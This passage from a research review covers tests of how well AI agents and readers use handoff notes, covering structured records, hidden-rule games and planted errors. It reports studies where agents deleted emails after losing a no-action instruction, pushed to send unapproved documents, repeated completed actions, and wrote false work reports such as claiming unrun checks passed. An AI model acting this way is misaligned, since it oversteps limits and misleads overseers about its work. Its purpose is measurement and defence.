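Li and colleagues compared a structured record with the most recent part of the transcript. They matched the two in length for every task, so length can't explain the difference in results. Each cell in the table gives the result with the recent transcript, then with the structured record.

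| Reader | Locating code (0 to 1) | Mean continuation score (0 to 100) | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.075 → 0.229 | 89.73 → 92.76 | 44.7% → 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.121 → 0.263 | 87.19 → 91.05 | 41.1% → 50.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.089 → 0.250 | 86.71 → 89.84 | 36.7% → 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.033 → 0.189 | 85.29 → 89.54 | 35.0% → 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.147 → 0.261 | 77.96 → 85.83 | 30.7% → 42.9% |
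| Kimi K2 | 0.031 → 0.192 | 82.78 → 79.45 | 27.5% → 36.5% |

Structured records helped all six readers locate code, but the readers that were best at locating it were not the best at continuing the task. One reason is that a reader can do much of the locating by copying from the records. When GPT-5 had come across relevant files, the structured records kept 93.0% of their paths on average, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcripts. Li and colleagues wrote a simple rule that copied file paths out of the records, and it identified relevant files about as well as the models did, which were clearly better only at choosing the right lines.

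To continue a task, the reader has to find the facts in the record, work out which still hold and which actions remain, and then put the answer in the required form. Gemini scored 86.48 on the conversation tasks, close to Claude's 86.74, but was about 6 points behind on the tool tasks and 10 on the file-work tasks.

GPT-5.4's lead at continuing may also be partly due to how Li and colleagues built the benchmark. GPT-5.4 drafted the continuation tasks, and the researchers used its trial answers to help choose which 739 of the 1,130 candidates to keep. Both steps could have favored tasks that suit GPT-5.4.

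GPT-5.4 met every criterion in 52.1% of the tasks with the structured record and only 57.9% with the full history. When Li and colleagues gave it the correct final state directly, the figure rose to 85.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out the current state, even when the model had all the evidence.

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 prose summaries. Its mean score was 87.34, lower than with the structured record or even the recent transcript. The length limit had cut off the ends of many summaries, but structured records still led by about 3 points on the conversation and tool tasks whose summaries were complete. KC and Budathoki found no such consistent lead for structured notes. HSC-Bench's criteria mostly concern particular facts, which probably suits a record divided into fields.

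### When the mean falls and the pass rate rises

Kimi K2's results look contradictory. With structured records its mean score fell by 3.33 points, but it met every criterion on 67 more tasks.

A reader's mean score can fall while its pass rate rises. Suppose two tasks have ten criteria each, and a reader must meet all ten to pass. With the transcript, the reader meets nine in each task, so its mean score is 90 and it passes neither. With the structured record, it meets all ten in one task and five in the other, so its mean score drops to 75 but it passes one task.

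Kimi K2's scores rose by 6.05 points on conversation tasks and fell by 9.43 on tool tasks. Formatting errors may be one cause of such large losses. If the scoring program can't read a final report, it treats every field as empty, so a single formatting error can make a reader fail most of the task's criteria.

The rise in the pass rate is less solid than it looks. When Li and colleagues also required the order status to match in another field of the report, the advantage of structured records became a disadvantage for five of the six readers, including Kimi K2, although four of those five intervals included zero. Only GPT-5.4 kept a clear gain. A pass rate depends heavily on the list of criteria because one miss fails the whole task. The experimenter should set the criteria before the runs and report both measures.

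Readers also respond differently to the same record, which average gains obscure. Structured records raised the score of at least one reader on 536 of the 739 continuation tasks, but of all six readers on only 48. A three-reader test with only a few tasks could therefore make almost any reader appear to benefit most.

### Repeating an action already carried out

The tool tasks in HSC-Bench also show that a reader can report past work correctly and still act wrongly. With structured records, the share of runs that correctly reported the completed actions rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the share that satisfied the limit of one address update barely changed, from 95.5% to 95.3%. In 19 of the tasks, both the transcript and the structured record plainly stated that the update was complete. Readers with the structured record still repeated the update in two of 114 runs, while readers with the transcript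 never did. Both repeats came from the same task, so the difference between the formats means little, but they show that a clear statement in the record doesn't guarantee that a reader will act accordingly.

Repeating a payment can be expensive, unlike repeating an address update, which does little harm. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms it and the payment goes through. Another model then takes over before the first has sent the receipt. If the second model starts again from the original request, it pays the invoice again. If it sees that the invoice is paid and declares the job done, it never sends the receipt.

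Deng and colleagues divide a task at handoff into fixed progress and open work. Fixed progress covers the choices the user has accepted and the actions that have taken effect, and open work is whatever the request still requires. Their system records both before the successor proposes anything. The successor must then present a plan for all the open work, and the system rejects any plan that repeats a completed action or leaves something out. The job counts as finished only when receipts from the live system confirm it.

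In tests of the system on five benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini started the tasks and GPT-5.5 took over. When GPT-5.5 simply continued, the average success rate was 58.9% and the runs cost $68.82. Adding the written account of fixed progress and open work raised success to 62.1%. The complete system reached 70.8% and cost $38.80. These scores reflect every kind of failure, so they don't show how many duplicate actions the system prevented. Omission seems to have been the more common problem, since 25 of the 43 rejected plans failed because they left out open work.

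For the three-reader test, the experimenter can make the same two lists from the writer's log, then count how many completed actions the reader repeated or reversed in each run and how many open items the reader finished. Someone should check the lists by hand, because in an audit Deng and colleagues' system found only 62 of 68 required changes. The test should also run in a simulation, so that a repeated payment doesn't spend real money.

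This kind of check catches errors that software tests miss. Suppose the writer in the invoice job had already emailed corrected invoices to some customers. A reader could fix tax.py correctly and then email those customers again, and every test would still pass.

### What these designs leave out

Only KC and Budathoki compare a same-model reader with cross-model readers. Deng and colleagues test only handoffs from a cheaper model to a stronger one, while *The Handoff Tax* (2026) and *AgentBaton* (2026) cover both directions.

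The main successor models in KC and Budathoki's experiment are also small by current standards. A stronger model might recover the same facts in fewer steps, so the size of the savings may not carry over. The experiment's effort figures exclude the work of writing the notes, which matters when deciding whether notes are worth having. Passing the official tests doesn't show that the code is easy to maintain. In HSC-Bench, the file-work tasks only require a progress report, so no reader edits a file.

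None of these experiments had a human reader, which is the largest gap. Most of the outcomes would still apply to a person continuing an agent's code, who can also solve the task, break finished work or pay an invoice twice. Effort is harder to compare. People don't use tokens, and a log of files opened and tests run wouldn't show the ten minutes someone spends puzzling over "susp tax per line". The experimenter should measure how long human readers take, including the time they spend reading the notes, and compare it with how long the same people or similar ones take without notes.

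## Asking questions that show what the notes contain

A reader that finishes the invoice job may have learned about the tax error from the record or found it by reading tax.py. Testers can distinguish the two by giving a reader the record without the files and asking it questions about the work.

Researchers have long judged summaries in a similar way. *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation* (2017) describes a system that writes questions from an original text and answers them using only the summary. According to *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020), questions can cover 91% of the units of information that people count in the best manual method. In the three-reader test, the questions come from the agent's work, and the readers answer them from the notes.

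### Listing the facts first

Before reading any of the notes, the experimenter should list the facts a successor needs. Questions written from the notes can't reveal what they omit, because the notes contain every answer.

Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, found that questions written from the text a model reads can inflate its score. The model scored 100% when the questions came from the code it read, but answered 27 of 45 when they came from the code's tests, which it never saw. The two sets of questions covered different code, so their source may not explain the whole gap.

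*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) went further and fixed the facts before any text existed. A program generated events in the lives of fictional users, a model turned them into chats and emails, and the questions came from the program's list of events. Real work has no such list, so the best substitutes are the original request, the writer's log and a correct solution to the task. Facts that the writer couldn't have known at the handoff point belong on a separate list, since their absence isn't a fault in the notes.

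Some facts don't need a question. Sam-Bodden also had models summarize the code in about 180 tokens. Readers of these summaries answered only 4 of the 45 questions, whether a small or a frontier model had written the summary. But a successor with the files can read the code, so a handoff record doesn't need to reproduce it. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* weights each fact by how much work rediscovering it would take. In the invoice job, the number of failing tests would get a low weight because one command reveals it, while the failed attempt with Decimal would get a high weight.

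### Writing the questions

Each fact gets one question. The structured notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment had fields for the problem, completed work, evidence, remaining uncertainty and the next action, which are good topics to start with. Failed attempts also need questions, as do restrictions, which summaries often lose. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions such as "don't act until I tell you to" into long histories and found that only 17% survived summarization on average.

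| Subject | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What is wrong with the invoices? | Totals are off by one cent |
| Completed work | When does invoice.py now round? | Once, at the end of the calculation |
| Failed attempt | What happened when the writer used Decimal throughout? | CSV import broke, so the writer undid the change |
| Open doubt | Has anyone confirmed that the rest of the error comes from tax.py? | No, the writer only suspects it |
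| Next step | What should the successor do first? | Read tax.py |
| Restriction | May the successor change legacy_export? | No, the accounting department relies on it |

The wrong options should be mistakes that a writer or reader could plausibly make. *FACTWASH* (2026), which describes a tool for checking rewritten memories, lists several ways in which a rewrite can alter a claim. It can turn a denial into an assertion, make a guess sound certain, or drop a condition, a date or the name of the person who made the claim. For the open doubt, the options could be:

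- Yes, a test confirmed it.
- No, the writer only suspects it.
- The writer checked and ruled it out.
- The note does not say.

Without the last option, a reader who finds no answer in the note has to guess, and would be right a third of the time here. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses a similar option and scores a summary by the share of questions that can be answered from it. That share isn't enough to judge a handoff note, because one that wrongly lists 43 of 43 tests as passing also supplies an answer. The experimenter has to compare the answers with the list of facts.

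Readers may guess even when they are allowed to say they don't know. When the model failed to answer correctly with the most accurate memory system in Spencer's long-term test, it stated something false 94% of the time instead of saying that it didn't know. With the least accurate system, the figure was 63%. To measure guessing, the experimenter can give each reader the questions with an irrelevant note. "The note does not say" is then always the correct answer, and any other choice is a guess.

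Readers can guess the answers to some questions without the record. For example, most programmers would expect the next step to include rerunning the failed tests. If readers must choose an answer in the trial run without the record, the experimenter can find these questions and rewrite or drop them.

The questions need other checks too:

- A model with the complete source material should be able to answer every question. In Spencer's check, it answered 215 of 220. The other five depended on claims in other people's emails, which the model declined to treat as facts.
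- The wording shouldn't give away the answer. In the first draft of the benchmark *MemTrace* (2026), 6.8% of the items failed this check, and 2.8% still did after correction.
- The question should make clear which moment it refers to. In the same draft, 38.7% of the items failed a check of this kind. "How many tests pass?" needs "at the handoff point", or a reader might answer for the start of the job.
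- Two people should agree on what counts as an answer. Bhargava and Barrento (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, had to reject 13 of 100 examples because the required facts were ambiguous.

Multiple-choice options can give away the meaning of terse notes. A reader puzzled by "frozen (acct)" may understand it only after seeing an option that mentions the accounting department. The experimenter can avoid this by asking for a short written answer before showing the options. Written answers need a grader, but grading can work well. The two models that graded Sam-Bodden's answers agreed on 94% of them.

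### Omission, misstatement and misreading

When a reader fails a question, the writer may have left the fact out (omission) or got it wrong (misstatement), or the reader may have misunderstood or overlooked a fact that is in the notes (misreading). The remedies differ, because a better writing instruction might fix an omission but won't help a reader who skims.

Omissions and misstatements also do different amounts of damage. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) studied summaries that kept a wrong conclusion but dropped the rule needed to correct it. Readers of these summaries repeated the wrong value in up to 39% of trials, while readers with an empty memory always declined to answer. Scoring both failures as "not correct" would hide this difference.

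With only one reader, a misreading looks like one of the other failures. Suppose a cross-model reader answers that the rounding code moved to the bottom of invoice.py. The writer may have written something false, or the reader may have misread "rounding → end". An expert can compare the note with the facts, but because they already know the answer, they will easily see it in three words of shorthand. To find out whether the note conveys the fact, the experimenter needs several readers who don't already know it.

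| Same-model successor | Cross-model reader | Human | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not say | Does not say | Does not say | The writer left the fact out |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Wrong in the same way | The writer got the fact wrong |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The human misread the note |
| Right | Does not say | Does not say | The writer used shorthand that only its own model understands, or the successor guessed |

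These patterns are only clues. All three readers can misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, so someone should still check the text wherever they give the same wrong answer. One person's mistake is also weak evidence about people in general, so each row of the grid needs several people or several runs.

Spencer's results suggest that misreading is uncommon when the text is clear. An auditing model compared the stored memories with the original facts and marked each fact as correct, distorted or absent. The answering model missed 1.6% of questions when the memory held the fact correctly and 24.2% when the fact was distorted or absent. Bad writing accounted for 79% of all misses. The same model did the audit and graded the answers, which may have inflated the association between faulty memories and missed questions. Terse notes, unlike these memories, could also cause far more misreading.

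The 24.2% also means the answering model still correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions about badly stored facts. It may have worked the facts out from other memories or guessed. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the note contains the fact, unless a reader without the note gets the same question wrong.

When a note omits a fact, the writer may have left it out or may never have known it. If the writer is a model, the experimenter can check by saving a copy of its session at the handoff point and asking the copy the same questions. If the copy answers correctly and the note lacks the fact, the writer knew it and left it out. The copy's answers must not reach the session that writes the note.

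### The hidden-rule games

Liu's November 2026 study of small text games with hidden rules is the most thorough use of such questions so far. Liu drafted 60 games, which the paper calls worlds, with the help of a coding agent and kept 56. Because Liu built the games, there is a complete list of what a player could learn.

In each life, the agent reads a text screen, replies with up to five short actions and sees the result. The life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a fatal rule. Nobody tells it the goal. Its score is the highest of five progress marks it reaches.

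One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation and the second completes it, but only if the dials match the setting shown by the lamps and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, the life ends. The agent wins the game by completing the operation four times.

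Each game has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and consecutive lives use different versions. A solution copied from one version reaches the goal in another at most 5% of the time, so a note has to convey the rules rather than a list of moves.

The 56 games have 323 facts in total, five to eight per game, and each fact has a multiple-choice question that includes the option "the note does not say". The facts cover how mechanisms work, the order of steps, goals, dangers, quantities and exceptions. Liu's reference note for each game, which the paper calls the designer's note, fits all the rules into the 300 characters allowed for an agent's note, so lack of space doesn't explain why an agent's note is missing a rule.

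Liu compared six conditions. The first two use single lives, and the others use sequences of eight.

| Condition | What the player of each life receives | What the writer of each note sees |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | (no notes) |
| Oracle | The designer's note | (no notes by agents) |
| Relay | The previous agent's note | The previous note and its own life |
| Compaction relay | The previous agent's note | The previous note and the log of every life so far |
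| Record relay | The log of every earlier life | (no notes) |
| Memory | Its own full history, because one agent plays all eight lives | (no notes) |

Solo corresponds to the no-record baseline, and Record relay corresponds to the full-history condition. Liu borrowed the comparison between Relay and Memory from an experiment in which people passed messages about video games.

All six models learned less in Relay than in Memory. The scores below are averages out of five. Those for Relay and Memory cover the last four lives, after the agents had time to learn.

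| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Loss: Memory minus Relay (95% interval) | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.66) | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 (0.31 to 0.96) | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 (0.45 to 0.89) | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 (0.35 to 0.84) | 48% |
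| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 (0.07 to 0.46) | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 (0.20 to 0.65) | 39% |

The last column is the loss divided by the model's gain from its full history (Memory minus Solo). The eighth agent in a relay did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life for four of the models, and about as well as one after two and a half or three lives for the other two.

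The loss depended on how long a game took to learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on the 13 games it could solve within two lives when it had its full history, but 1.01 on the 23 that took it more than four lives or it never solved. If one life is enough to work out the rules, the writer only has to write them down.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

Relay differs from Memory in three ways. A new agent plays each life, it gets 300 characters instead of the log, and the writer of those characters has seen only the previous note and one life. Liu used the two middle conditions to separate these effects. With M for the Memory score, R for Relay, F for Record relay and C for Compaction relay:

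M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The equation always holds, because F and C cancel out. It is informative because each bracket compares two conditions that differ in only one respect. M − F is the loss from changing the agent, F − C is the loss from compressing the log once, and C − R is the further loss from compressing it repeatedly, with each summary built on the last.

On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the scores were M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65. The total loss of 2.59 marks consists of −0.05 from changing the agent, 0.82 from compressing once and 1.82 from compressing repeatedly. Liu did the same for two other models, using the ten games where each lost most.

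| Model | Total loss | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent caused little or no loss. The intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra include zero, and fresh copies of GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than the agent that had played every life. Summarizing summaries caused most of the loss for the two stronger models, 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It caused only 40% of GPT-5.6 Terra's loss, slightly less than compressing once did, perhaps because a weaker model is also worse at summarizing a long log.

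These ten-game figures probably exaggerate the loss. Picking the games with the largest gap between Memory and Relay favors games in which Relay happened to do badly, so it also inflates the loss attributed to repeated compression. But the main finding doesn't depend on this choice. Across all 56 games, letting GPT-6.1 Sol's note writers read the full log recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%.

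Liu's explanation is that a rule may take several lives to work out. An agent that has seen only one life doesn't know which observations matter, so it leaves them out, and the next agent can't combine them with its own. An agent that reads the whole log can combine observations from different lives. In a three-reader test, then, a record may lack a fact because an earlier summary dropped it, so the experimenter should note how many times the writer's history had been compacted before the handoff.

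### What Liu's questions found

Liu used the separate reader model's answers to grade each fact in a note as right, wrong or absent. By the fifth life, GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes had about 50% of the facts right, and the figure stayed there. About 6% were wrong and about 44% were missing. GPT-6 Astra's late notes were similar, so in these games the notes left facts out much more often than they got them wrong.

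Facts missing from one note also tended to stay missing, appearing in the next only about 15% of the time. Giving the writers the full log helped. On the games Liu graded for this comparison, the share of facts that GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes got right rose from 24% to 47%, under the same 300-character limit.

Liu checked the grading with a second reader model. The two readers agreed on 91.1% of 1,591 judgments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement.

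The remaining 8.9%, about 140 judgments, are the most relevant to a three-reader test. Liu examined ten of them and found that the main reader was right each time and the second reader had misread the note. If Liu had used only the second reader, he would have attributed those errors to the notes. Agreement can't reveal mistakes that both readers make, though, and ten cases are too few to estimate how common misreading was.

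### What the games show about readers

The writer and the player were the same model in every relay, so the small drop in performance from changing the agent applies only to same-model successors. A different model or a person might do worse with the same log.

The performance loss from compressing once also combines two causes. A player in Compaction relay may do worse than one in Record relay because the note lacks something or because the player misunderstood it. Liu's split traces the loss to the step from log to note but can't show how much comes from the writer and how much from the reader.

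The designer's notes come closest to a test with several readers, because all six models received the same text. The models' average scores ranged from 4.61 to 4.99 out of 5, so a clear note can work for models of very different ability. But Liu had refined these notes in trials with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and agents' own notes aren't refined this way. A natural next experiment is to give GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes to the other five models, both as players and as readers answering the questions.

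### Why good answers aren't enough

A question can point the reader to something they would otherwise have missed. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without openly contradicting it. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. They tested each model in three ways: by asking whether the old fact still held, by making a request that assumed it did, and by making an ordinary request that depended on the current situation.

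| Model | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% |

These figures are for cases where both remarks concern the same fact, and the models did worse when the connection was less direct. A reader of the invoice record could likewise say correctly that nobody has confirmed the tax theory, yet still agree to help a colleague announce that tax.py was the cause. The experimenter can include a few requests with false assumptions like this one. It also helps to ask an open question, such as "What is the state of the work, and what would you do next?", before asking about particular facts. Readers who have answered the questions shouldn't then do the resuming task for the same record, because the questions will have told them what to look for.

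Even without a hint from the question, a reader can know a fact and fail to act on it. Wang and colleagues had an agent suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. It deleted nothing before its history was summarized, but afterward it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. Repeating the instruction in the next message only reduced the number of sessions to 13. Another example is the address updates that Li and colleagues' readers repeated.

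A question's wording affects whether it detects this problem. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it, but the handoff note calls the approval a formality. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. That agent would correctly answer "no" to "Has security approved this?" A better question is "What has to happen before anyone can send this?", because it tests whether the reader understands that the approval is required.

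Good behavior doesn't prove the note was good, either. In the same study, agents working from damaged notes chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time, partly because their original instructions let them proceed despite mere caveats. Telling them to check for authorization cut the rate to 1.6%, although the notes were as defective as before. In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, the summary lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, but the agent deleted emails in only 28 of those. Checking only the mailboxes would have missed the other 47 losses.

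The experimenter should therefore pair the most important questions with actions in the resuming task. For the legacy_export folder, one group of readers would answer whether they may change it, and a similar group would do the repair while the experimenter checks whether they change it. If most of the first group answer correctly but many in the second group change the folder anyway, clarifying that line of the record may not solve the problem.

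## Testing whether readers notice errors in the notes

A reader who understands the notes perfectly can still be misled if the notes are wrong. To test whether readers notice errors, the experimenter plants some in the notes and counts how many each reader catches. Agents also make their own errors, but the experimenter seldom has a complete list of them.

### Which errors to plant

The errors should resemble the ones agents really make. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports by coding agents with the logs of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. For the invoice job, the experimenter could plant five kinds of error:

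| Error | True version | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| False result | 41 of 43 tests pass, and both failures concern refunds | 42 of 43 tests pass, and the one failure concerns refunds |
| Check that never happened | Nobody has tried a real CSV import since then | A real CSV import has worked fine since then |
| Outdated fact | invoice.py now rounds once, at the end | invoice.py still rounds each line as it goes |
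| Dropped warning | legacy_export must stay unchanged because accounting relies on it | legacy_export holds the older export code from before the redesign |
| Guess written as a finding | The remaining error may come from tax.py, but nobody has checked | The remaining error comes from tax.py, as a check has confirmed |

The sentence that replaces the dropped warning is true, so that note contains a gap and no false statement.

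Yang, He and colleagues describe real errors similar to several of these. One agent reduced a code checker's output to its summary line, which didn't show whether there were errors, and reported "All clean". Another called a website "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version. Of the 339 faulty claims they classified, 25 presented an unproven cause as established.

Agents also often report checks they didn't do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent claimed its review was complete or didn't mention that it wasn't. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) checked ten reported fixes from a working multi-agent system against its code, and four failed.

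Omissions probably outnumber false statements in most notes. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) found that its own method for updating an agent's memory omitted information in 8.08% of updates, distorted it in 0.14% and invented it in 0.01%. An experiment comparing how readers handle each kind of error works best with equal numbers of each. But to estimate how many errors readers would catch in practice, the experimenter should weight the results by how often each kind occurs.

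### Planting errors without leaving a trace

Readers can spot an edit by its length, its style or a contradiction with the next sentence. The experimenter should change as few words as possible and keep the abbreviations of a terse note. It also helps to replace some true statements in the clean copies with other true ones, so that readers can't use signs of editing to find the errors.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered logs of agent runs, then showed a strong model each original beside its altered copy and asked which one had been altered. They accepted the alterations only when the model did no better than chance, which took five rounds of repairs to their editing script.

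Each note should contain at most one planted error, because a reader who finds one will look harder for others. Most notes should contain none. An outdated fact should keep its original date, since a newer date can make it much more persuasive.

### What a reader needs to catch each error

A reader can catch some errors from the note alone. If the experimenter changes "41 of 43" to "43 of 43" but leaves the clause about two failures, the note contradicts itself. The version in the table, with 42 passes and one failure, is consistent, so the reader has to run the tests to catch the error. The reader has to open invoice.py to catch the outdated fact.

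The claim about the CSV import is harder to check. A reader can try an import now, but even if it succeeds, only the writer's log can show whether the writer ever tried one. Nothing in the note or the files reveals that the warning about legacy_export is missing, although the original request or someone in accounting might.

A false explanation can look reasonable until someone checks the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary of a patient's record attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". A clinician who read the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test hadn't been done.

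The experimenter should label every planted error with the evidence needed to catch it, confirm that an expert with that evidence can catch it, and report results separately for each kind of evidence. If a reader misses an error without having access to the evidence, the miss shows a limit of inspecting notes rather than a weakness of the reader.

### Three measures of noticing

| Measure | What the reader is asked to do | What counts as noticing |
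|---|---|---|
| Flags the error when asked | List any wrong or unsupported statements | The reader names the planted statement |
| Flags the error unprompted | Continue the job | The reader mentions the problem in its messages or final report |
| Avoids acting on the error | Continue the job | The reader doesn't take the step that the error invites |

The review needs its own group of readers, because asking them to check the notes alerts them to possible errors. In one test, Dai and colleagues had an agent's software add a sentence the model had never produced to each of 14 records. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 when asked whether each record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

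For the third measure, the experimenter has to confirm that the reader saw the error. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave AI agents a tool that returned false findings about medical images. Claude Sonnet 5 changed a correct answer in only 20% of the 15 cases, but in 7 of them it never called the tool, so it never saw the false finding. In the other eight, it changed its answer 37.5% of the time.

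The test also needs a comparison group with a clean copy of the note, because a reader who leaves legacy_export alone may simply have had no reason to touch it. The useful measure is how much more often readers change the folder when the warning is missing.

### Scoring hits and false alarms

A reader that flags every statement catches every error, so the share of errors caught isn't enough to rank readers. Suppose two readers review the same set of notes, which contain 20 planted errors and 40 true statements:

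| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors flagged | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| True statements flagged | 3 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Hit rate (H) | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 7.5% | 50% |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | −1.44 | 0.00 |
| d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 1.69 | 0.84 |

Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is a measure from signal detection theory of how well a reader tells false statements from true ones. It equals z(proportion of false statements flagged) minus z(proportion of true statements flagged). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reader that flags true and false statements equally often has a d′ of 0, whether it flags 5% of them or 95%.

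Reader B catches four more errors than Reader A but also flags half of the true statements. Of Reader A's 15 flags, 12 mark real errors, compared with only 16 of Reader B's 36.

The formula can also be used to estimate how the readers would compare if they were equally suspicious. Reader A would catch about 95% of the errors, or 19 of the 20, at a false-alarm rate of 50%, and Reader B would catch only five or six at a rate of 7.5%. Reader B is therefore the worse detector, although its tendency to flag more could be useful where a missed error would be very harmful. These estimates assume that a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve for true statements and another of equal width for false ones.

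Sixty statements are too few for a firm conclusion. The difference in d′ is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.55, so chance could explain it. A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of zero makes d′ infinite. A common correction for this adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total of statements.

Warnings removed from the notes need separate scoring because they leave no statement for readers to flag. The experimenter can ask readers whether anything important is missing, then compare how often they say yes for notes with a warning removed and for intact notes.

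### How well readers detect altered records

Dai and colleagues measured both rates for three models and a group of people. They used full logs of short coding runs, not handoff notes. In each of 115 copies, a script removed an entry, changed one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or added something that never happened. Readers saw one copy at a time. Three people judged each copy, and the human figures use their majority verdict.

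| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 0.9 |

Gemini flagged the most altered copies, but Claude was better at telling altered copies from originals. The people flagged the fewest, but their d′ is about the same as DeepSeek's. One person alone would probably have done worse than a majority of three.

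Omissions were even harder to notice. In a separate test, neither model could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude called 7 of 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones.

Checking the record against a second source helped much more than reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log outside the agent's software and used a program to compare it with the agent's own record. On a later set of runs, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. This method wouldn't work directly on handoff notes, because a program can't match a summary with a log line by line.

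A model that has the log can make that comparison itself. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports written by agents, along with the logs of the work, and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It flagged 60% of the unfaithful claims and about 4% of the faithful ones, a d′ of about 2.0. When told to check each claim using a guide to common reporting errors, it flagged 87% and 2%, and d′ rose to about 3.1. That gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst readers in the table above, so all readers in a three-reader test need the same review instructions.

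Testers also shouldn't take a reader's word that it verified something. Dai and colleagues asked the three models to quote their evidence and to say whether it came from anything other than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of evidence that came from other sources by 18 to 55 percentage points. Testers can instead check the reader's log to see which files it opened and which tests it ran.

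### Acting on wrong or outdated notes

Several 2026 experiments measured what models do with false information when nobody asks them to look for it. *The Memory Trust Gap* gave four small Qwen models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) notes containing an outdated value. When nothing contradicted the note, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. When the prompt also contained the correct value from an authoritative source, the smallest model still followed the note 19% of the time, while the other three almost never did.

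That resistance disappeared when the researchers made the note look more current than the correct source. The largest model then followed the note every time, and the smallest followed it 63% of the time. In a further experiment, the researchers varied four features of the note independently. A newer date increased reliance on the note by 52 and 56 percentage points in the two larger models, and by 26 and 15 in the two smaller ones. An official-sounding source added 11 to 14 points in all four models. The larger models were better at reading the dates, which may be why false dates misled them more.

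Accurately labeling every item with its source and date raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%. These models are much smaller than the ones that usually run as agents, so the figures may not carry over. But a handoff record could easily include the source and date of each claim.

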